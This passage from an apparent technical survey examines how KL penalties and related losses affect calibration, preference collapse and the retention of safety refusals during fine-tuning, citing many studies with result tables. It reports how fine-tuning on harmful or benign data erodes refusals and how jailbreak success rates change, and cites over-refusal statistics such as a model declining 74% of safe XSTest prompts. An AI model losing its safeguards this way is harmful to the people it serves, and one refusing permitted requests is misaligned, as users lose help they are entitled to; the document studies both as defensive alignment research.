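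The ceiling did better than any tested value of β. It gave an ECE of 0.362 at all three values. This is odd because the ceiling applies after the log-ratio is multiplied by β, so it allows log-ratios four times as large at β = 0.05 as at β = 0.2. Forward KL DPO also stops training early on each pair and might limit overconfidence for the same reason, but that benefit would come from training less rather than from covering the reference's outputs.

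### When people are divided

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the reference model gives the two answers equal probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The table shows the results of the optimal-policy formulas for each KL direction, using this gap and the gap from a 90–10 split.

| Penalty | People divided 60–40 | People divided 90–10 |
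|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL, β = 1 | 60–40 | 90–10 |
| Reverse KL, β = 0.1 | 98–2 | Almost 100–0 |
| Forward KL, β = 1 | 60–40 | 82–18 |
| Forward KL, β = 0.1 | 89–11 | 98–2 |

At β = 0.1, the usual reverse KL penalty turns a modest majority into near unanimity, even with a perfect reward model. Forward KL exaggerates the majority less at the same β, giving an 89–11 split, but reverse KL would give the same split at a β of about 0.19. At β = 1, forward KL understates a large majority.

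This exaggeration may also help explain why larger values of β gave lower ECE in Wang and colleagues' experiment. If 60% of people prefer a response, the calibrated probability that a random person chose it is 60%, but the optimal policy's relative probability for it is 98% at β = 0.1, 79% at β = 0.3 and 61% at β = 0.9.

With reverse KL at β = 1, the optimal policy matches people's preferences only if the reference is evenly split between the two answers. If the reference gives A 20% and B 80%, the optimal policy gives A 27% and B 73%, so A remains less common even though most people prefer it.

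Matching the proportions of raters' preferences is a sensible goal for questions of taste, but not for questions of fact. If 40% of raters prefer a wrong answer about a drug's safety, the model shouldn't give that answer 40% of the time. The rewards are also the same whether a population is firmly divided 60–40 or everybody in it slightly prefers A.

### Preference collapse and the matching regulariser

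Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse", where a model practically ignores the minority's preference. They attribute it to the reference model as well as to a small β. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt from a reference model (Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B), that model often gave one response an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

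They suspect that length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, ten extra tokens make a response roughly a thousand times less likely. A large difference in probability between two texts therefore doesn't always mean the model strongly prefers the opinion in one of them. For example, a model could suggest coffee and tea equally often and still be far more likely to produce a particular sentence about coffee than a particular one about tea.

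Their remedy is to choose a different regulariser, R, so that maximising the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) produces the preferences implied by the rewards:

π(y) = exp( r(y) ) / Σ exp( r(y′) ), where the sum is over all responses y′

As in the forward KL derivation, the gain from a little extra probability, here r + R + πR′, must be the same for every response. The desired policy also satisfies r = log π + constant. Combining the two gives

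R + πR′ = −log π + constant

One solution is R = −log π, and the others differ from it only by terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so the new objective is

E[ r(x, y) ] + H(π)

In the example, this gives 60–40 whatever the reference's starting probabilities are. It is an extreme case of giving entropy its own weight, as H-DPO does, with the reference removed.

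Removing the reference can shift most of the probability to nonsense, because nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. If 10²⁰ nonsensical texts each score 20 points below a good answer, together they are still about 200 billion times as likely as that answer. OPT-1.3B trained without the reference had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2,344 equally likely tokens at each step.

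Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only where the reference's probability is above a threshold, and use an ordinary reverse KL term elsewhere. They prove that the policy then matches the rewards among the responses above the threshold. Their experiments used thresholds of 0.1 to 0.5, presumably applied token by token, because at most three whole responses to a prompt can each have a probability of 0.3 or more. The theorem is about whole responses, so it doesn't cover that version.

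For each test prompt, they took two responses and measured mismatch as the KL divergence between the model's relative probabilities for the two and the reward model's preferences. The table shows the results behind the main numbers they report.

| Model | Penalty | Mismatch | Average length | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Reverse KL | 2.23 | 108 | 1.05 | 4.82 |
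| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Matching, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 0.79 | 5.64 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Reverse KL | 1.16 | 110 | 1.85 | 6.81 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Matching, threshold 0.5 | 0.68 | 229 | 1.71 | 7.08 |

The mismatch fell by 30% for Llama and 41% for OPT, but the responses became more than twice as long, probably because −log π is never negative, so each extra token can add to the reward. The entropy figures fell even though the method rewards entropy, but they appear to be averages per token. Llama's entropy multiplied by response length rose from about 113 nats to about 201, so its total entropy seems to have risen mainly because its responses got longer.

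The experiment compares the models with a reward model, not with people, so it doesn't show that the models' answers reflect how people are divided. In 2025, Xiao and colleagues also used preference collapse to explain ordinary overconfidence on multiple-choice questions. They argue that a model trained to favour one of two responses too strongly also learns to favour one of the options A to D too strongly, whether or not that option is correct. To reduce this overconfidence, they fine-tuned on known answers instead of using the matching regulariser.

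## Which KL terms preserve refusals?

A KL penalty directly protects refusals only if it is computed on harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, constraints on early tokens or on words typical of refusals have preserved most refusals. Models often lose fewer refusals in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, but the best evidence suggests this is mainly because they train on their own outputs, and much less because of the KL penalty.

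### Three places for the penalty

The usual KL penalty is an average over the training prompts. If these are all mathematics problems, the objective has the same value whether the policy refuses every harmful request or none. Refusals then survive only if updates that barely change the mathematics answers also barely change the answers to harmful requests. This may well happen, since both depend on the same weights, but the objective doesn't guarantee it.

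A KL penalty on a separate set of harmful prompts preserves refusals more directly. It holds the policy near the reference's refusal rate, so if the reference complies with a quarter of harmful requests, the penalty preserves that compliance too. Raising the refusal rate requires another loss, such as cross-entropy (the ordinary supervised loss) on examples of refusals.

Such training also needs a penalty in a third place, on benign prompts. A model trained only on refusals may decline the harmless question "How do I kill a Python process?" because of the word "kill". XSTest measures this over-refusal with 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a common compromise, a weighted sum of one loss on refusals and another on helpful answers to benign prompts. More weight on refusals makes the model safer but can make it less useful.

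The direction of the KL probably matters less for preserving refusals than the choice of prompts. Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time. If outputs are classed only as refusing or complying, a drop in the policy's refusal rate to 50% gives a reverse KL of 1.27 nats and a forward KL of 0.60. A drop to 1% gives 3.8 and 4.4. Both directions penalise the drop, but only if the KL is averaged over prompts that include harmful requests.

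### Refusal training that lowered refusals

Even training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce refusals. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tried to make two models refuse more often using DPO. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model chose between two responses of the same type. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts.

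| Model | Refusals before DPO (%) | Refusals after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4 | 33.4 |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the fall, because the training had no helpfulness goal.

DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair, and in this case much of the lost probability shifted to compliant responses. Razin and colleagues found the same effect with single-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

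A simplified example shows how this can happen. A model's internal state is a list of numbers, and each possible next word has its own list of the same length. The model scores a word by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1), where the first number is how affirmative the word is. DPO moves the internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, 0). The scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" then change in proportion to 0.5, −0.5 and −0.75. The score of "No" rises relative to that of "Never", which lowers the loss, but the score of "Yes" rises relative to both.

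For whole responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

H_w and H_l are the sums of the model's internal states along the chosen and rejected responses. The score is the earlier expression for the change in the chosen response's log-probability, with the sign reversed and internal states in place of gradients, so a high score predicts a fall in that log-probability. In tests on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

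Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of SORRY-Bench pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but refusals fell again when more were kept. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusals.

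Adding an explicit KL penalty on the same prompts might not have helped much. If the refusal rate changed equally on every prompt, Llama's drop from 74.4% to 33.4% could have added as little as 0.37 nats of reverse KL, a penalty of 0.037 units of reward at β = 0.1. A KL penalty does little to preserve refusals when the reference model already complies fairly often.

### Protecting the first few tokens

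Most of the evidence on protecting particular token positions comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the token-level KL between safety-trained models and their base versions on harmful answers, and found it much higher at the first few tokens than later. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

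Training can easily produce this shortcut. When the researchers started the base Llama model's answers with a refusal phrase, its harmful-response rate fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Normal training also does little to change later tokens. People rarely write examples that begin to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a policy that has learned to refuse from the first word seldom produces a harmful opening, so the reward hardly ever affects what comes after one.

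The shortcut also makes refusals easy to lose, since later fine-tuning has to change only a few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore limited how fast fine-tuning could change each position. Let ρ_t be the log-ratio between the model being fine-tuned and the original safe model for the training token at position t. Their loss multiplies that token's ordinary gradient by

2σ( −β_t ρ_t )

The factor that scales each token's gradient is 1 at the start of training and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the original model. "Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" sets β_t, which controls how fast the factor shrinks, to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once a token's log-probability has risen by 2 nats, the factor is 0.54 at the first position, 0.04 at the next four and 0.90 later. The loss can be derived from a KL-regularised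 objective, but it acts only on training responses and never moves a token's probability back towards its original value, so it slows the decline in refusals without restoring any.

The table shows harmful-response rates on HEx-PHI and scores on the new task, all in percent. The benign tasks are summarising conversations (Samsum), writing database queries (SQL) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Model and training data | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, constrained | Task score, ordinary | Task score, constrained |
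|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful examples | 1.5 | 88.9 | 4.6 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Samsum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, harmful examples | 1.8 | 81.6 | 1.9 | – | – |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, Samsum | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |

The constraint prevented nearly all the loss of safety from harmful data. For Llama, it also prevented nearly all the loss from training on Samsum and SQL, with little effect on task performance. Training on GSM8K did little damage to Llama's safety, and the constraint reduced the improvement in mathematics by about a quarter. Gemma hardly became less safe on benign data even without the constraint.

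The alternative is to make refusals depend on more than the opening. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on responses that switch back to a refusal partway through. They also included benign prompts with answers written by the original model, which amounts to a forward KL penalty on those prompts. The success rate of one standard automated attack fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on the AdvBench benchmark, while the model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Later fine-tuning on benign data also did less damage, but the model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

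In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses about three times as much in total as ordinary DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. This is evidence that preference training can change more than the first few words, but it doesn't show that the change would survive further training.

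### Protecting particular words

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, another form of supervised fine-tuning, which protects a small set of tokens instead of a set of positions. PACT compares a safe model with its base version on harmful prompts and selects the 50 tokens whose probabilities in the safe model most exceed those in the base version. These include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising these tokens' scores in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B cut its harmful-response rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising random tokens' scores had almost no effect.

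During fine-tuning, PACT adds a forward KL penalty over these tokens:

L = cross-entropy + 3 KL( p̃_ref ‖ p̃_θ )

Here p̃_θ is the policy's distribution over the 50 tokens, and p̃_ref is the reference's, with each probability multiplied by a weight for how strongly the token marks safe behaviour. If two tokens are equally likely under the reference but have weights of 3 and 1, p̃_ref gives them 75% and 25%. The penalty therefore isn't zero when training starts. It pushes the policy towards the most safety-related tokens as well as preserving what the reference does.

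The penalty may also miss a large drop in the total probability of the 50 tokens. The description suggests that the program rescales the policy's probabilities to sum to one within the set. If so, only the proportions among the 50 tokens count, and halving all their probabilities would not change the penalty. In practice, however, these tokens' scores at the first four positions stayed much closer to the original model's than in ordinary fine-tuning.

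PACT also changes the predictions of the reference, a safe model. When a training example contains a harmful answer, the reference predicts each token after a harmful opening, which weakens its tendency to refuse. PACT therefore computes the reference's predictions a second time without the prompt and mixes the two sets of predictions, mostly near the start of the response.

The main tests used 5,000 training examples, 10% of them harmful. The table gives accuracy on the new task and the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. "Early tokens" is Qi and colleagues' constraint. SST-2 and AG News are text classification tasks.

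| Model and task | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, early tokens | Harmful, PACT | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, early tokens | Accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 81.7 | 56.0 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SST-2 | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 20.5 | 95.9 | 92.3 | 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 | 89.9 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
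| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 | 75.7 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

PACT kept far more refusals than the early-token constraint and usually lost less than one point of accuracy, though it lost about three on SST-2. The early-token constraint did much worse than in Qi and colleagues' tests, which used other models, data and benchmarks. With no harmful training data, ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals only slightly. On AG News, it raised Qwen's HarmBench rate from 7.0% to 8.0%. With PACT, the rate was 6.0%, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

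Wang and colleagues also added PACT's parts one at a time on AG News. An ordinary KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left the HarmBench rate at 73.0%. Restricting the penalty to the 50 tokens lowered the rate to 69.0%, and weighting them lowered it to 51.5%. Mixing in the reference's predictions made without the prompt then cut it to 10.5%. A frozen safe model's predictions are a poor target after a harmful opening, and the largest gain came from changing that target on harmful examples, not from restricting the penalty to a few tokens.

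The study doesn't measure over-refusal. A method that favours words such as "cannot" could easily increase it, so this is a serious omission.

### Keeping the model willing to answer

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, measured both kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. The loss on harmful prompts was cross-entropy on refusals that the model had written when instructed to refuse. The loss on benign prompts was forward KL from the frozen original model. This is supervised self-distillation, with no preference pairs.

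Training on the refusals alone made the model refuse far too much:

| Measure | Before (%) | After refusal training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful political requests | 9.47 | 84.75 |
| Unsafe responses on three general benchmarks | 26.26 | 0.14 |
| Refusals of safe XSTest prompts | 2.00 | 74.00 |

This model would look almost perfect if judged only by unsafe responses. In a separate set of runs, adding about 5,000 benign prompts with the forward KL loss reduced XSTest refusals to 15.2% when the answers came from an outside dataset and to 5.2% when Qwen3-8B wrote them. Unsafe responses rose modestly with Qwen3-8B's own answers.

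The source of the answers may matter because the chain rule for forward KL requires text sampled from the reference model. With answers from elsewhere, the loss constrains the policy after text that the reference model might never produce. However, the researchers also checked that the model's own answers weren't refusals, which may explain some of the improvement.

Training on benign prompts close to the harmful ones had a more local effect. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts on the same subject, one harmful and one acceptable, and trained on the acceptable ones. On 1,539 held-out pairs, refusals of acceptable prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. These comparisons are good evidence for including benign prompts, but they don't show that forward KL is the best loss to use on them, because they add the new prompts and the KL loss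 together and none uses reverse KL. All the main results come from one model and one topic.

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, instead use reverse KL on benign prompts and set limits for refusals:

minimise E[ KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref ) ] over benign prompts, so that

π_θ(refusal | x) ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt x

π_θ(refusal | x) ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt x

The reference is helpful but unsafe, so a KL penalty on harmful prompts would preserve the very behaviour that training is meant to remove.

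The limits apply to each prompt separately. A limit on the average would allow a model to always refuse nine requests and always comply with the tenth, for an average refusal rate of 90%. Each training prompt therefore has its own penalty weight, which rises while the prompt's limit is violated and falls once the limit is met. An optional relaxation lets unusually difficult prompts miss their limits, with a penalty for doing so.

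The researchers tested the method on Llama-7B, a model from 2023. The trained model refused all held-out harmful prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell by 5%. With limits on the average, or with the other methods, the win rate fell by 9% at the same refusal rate. The next table shows how far each model moved on benign prompts and how often a separate classifier judged its responses to unsafe prompts to be harmless. The table includes two average limits, one stricter than the other, and SafeDPO, a version of DPO for safety.

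| Method | KL on benign prompts | Harmless responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO, best setting shown | 1.0 ± 1.0 | 47 ± 30 |
| Fixed penalty | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 71 ± 9 |
| Average limit, first setting | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 53 ± 10 |
| Average limit, second setting | 5.0 ± 1.0 | 78 ± 30 |
| Separate limits | 0.20 ± 0.08 | 96 ± 2 |

Hounie and colleagues thus got more refusals with less change elsewhere. They didn't fine-tune the model again afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether the refusals would survive further training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) gives a reason to test this, arguing that refusals trained as fixed texts are fragile when a model continues to learn. It examines retention after both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

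### Does reinforcement learning lose fewer refusals?

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models' harmful-response rates before and after training on mathematics or code. The rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserves safety.

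The average hides a less reassuring pattern. These are the rates on 1,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful, before (%) | Harmful, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
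| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Verifiable rewards, code | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Verifiable rewards, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 | 52.6 |

The 32B model's safety fell by about four standard errors after reinforcement learning. The largest safety improvements were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused before training. Reinforcement learning still reduced the 32B model's safety much less than supervised fine-tuning did. But the two supervised models were public ones that other teams had trained on their own data, so the models differed in more than the training method.

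It is also weak evidence about the penalty, because Cho and colleagues used a β of only 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B one, and ran no version without a penalty. They prove that safety stays the same at the optimum if a response's success is independent of its safety on each prompt. But the objective specifies no optimum for harmful prompts outside the training set. Their fallback bound limits the change in safety to the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the reference. With a tiny β, this bound exceeds 1 whenever the reference solves a problem less than half the time, so it rules nothing out in those cases.

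Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the KL penalty in *Retaining by Doing* (2025). They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and measured the average drop in scores on other tasks, including two safety datasets. For the largest model of each family, the average drop was between 5.6 and 38.5 points after supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers, and at most 3.4 points after GRPO.

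GRPO gave about the same balance of learning and forgetting with a KL penalty (β = 0.05) as without one (β = 0), except when Llama was trained on instruction following. This suggests that the penalty usually wasn't what prevented forgetting in this study.

A further experiment suggests that the source of the training text affects forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers that the original model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and the model learned the new task about as well as with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The original model's answers were responses to the new task's prompts, so this result doesn't contradict the evidence for rehearsing the reference model's answers on the prompts that need protection.

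The result seems to conflict with the idea that forward KL preserves old behaviour, since, as Lambert notes, supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL towards its target, while reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. Chen and colleagues explain the result with a target made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. If the policy is a single bell curve, it loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old curve under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. If the policy has two curves, reverse KL moves the second to the new task and leaves the first almost untouched, while forward KL reduces the first curve's overlap by 0.12. Real language models are probably more like the policy with two curves.

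Chen and colleagues also found that the KL from the original model didn't always predict forgetting, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues reported a close correlation. But Chen and colleagues' evidence on refusals is indirect, because they average the safety datasets with tests of other abilities, so stable mathematics scores could mask a fall in refusals.

When training is meant to add refusals, a strong KL penalty can hinder it by tying the policy to a model that doesn't yet refuse enough. *Beyond SFT* (2025) finds that supervised safety training of reasoning models depends heavily on the dataset and often weakens their reasoning, while reinforcement learning balances safety and reasoning better. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trains models with RLHF so that their safety survives later fine-tuning. It tests refusals on HarmBench after supervised fine-tuning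 on instructions or mathematics, or reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback. A smaller KL coefficient β during the safety stage let the method find policies that kept more of their safety reward after later fine-tuning. Once the safe model becomes the reference, a strong penalty on harmful prompts would help keep the refusals.
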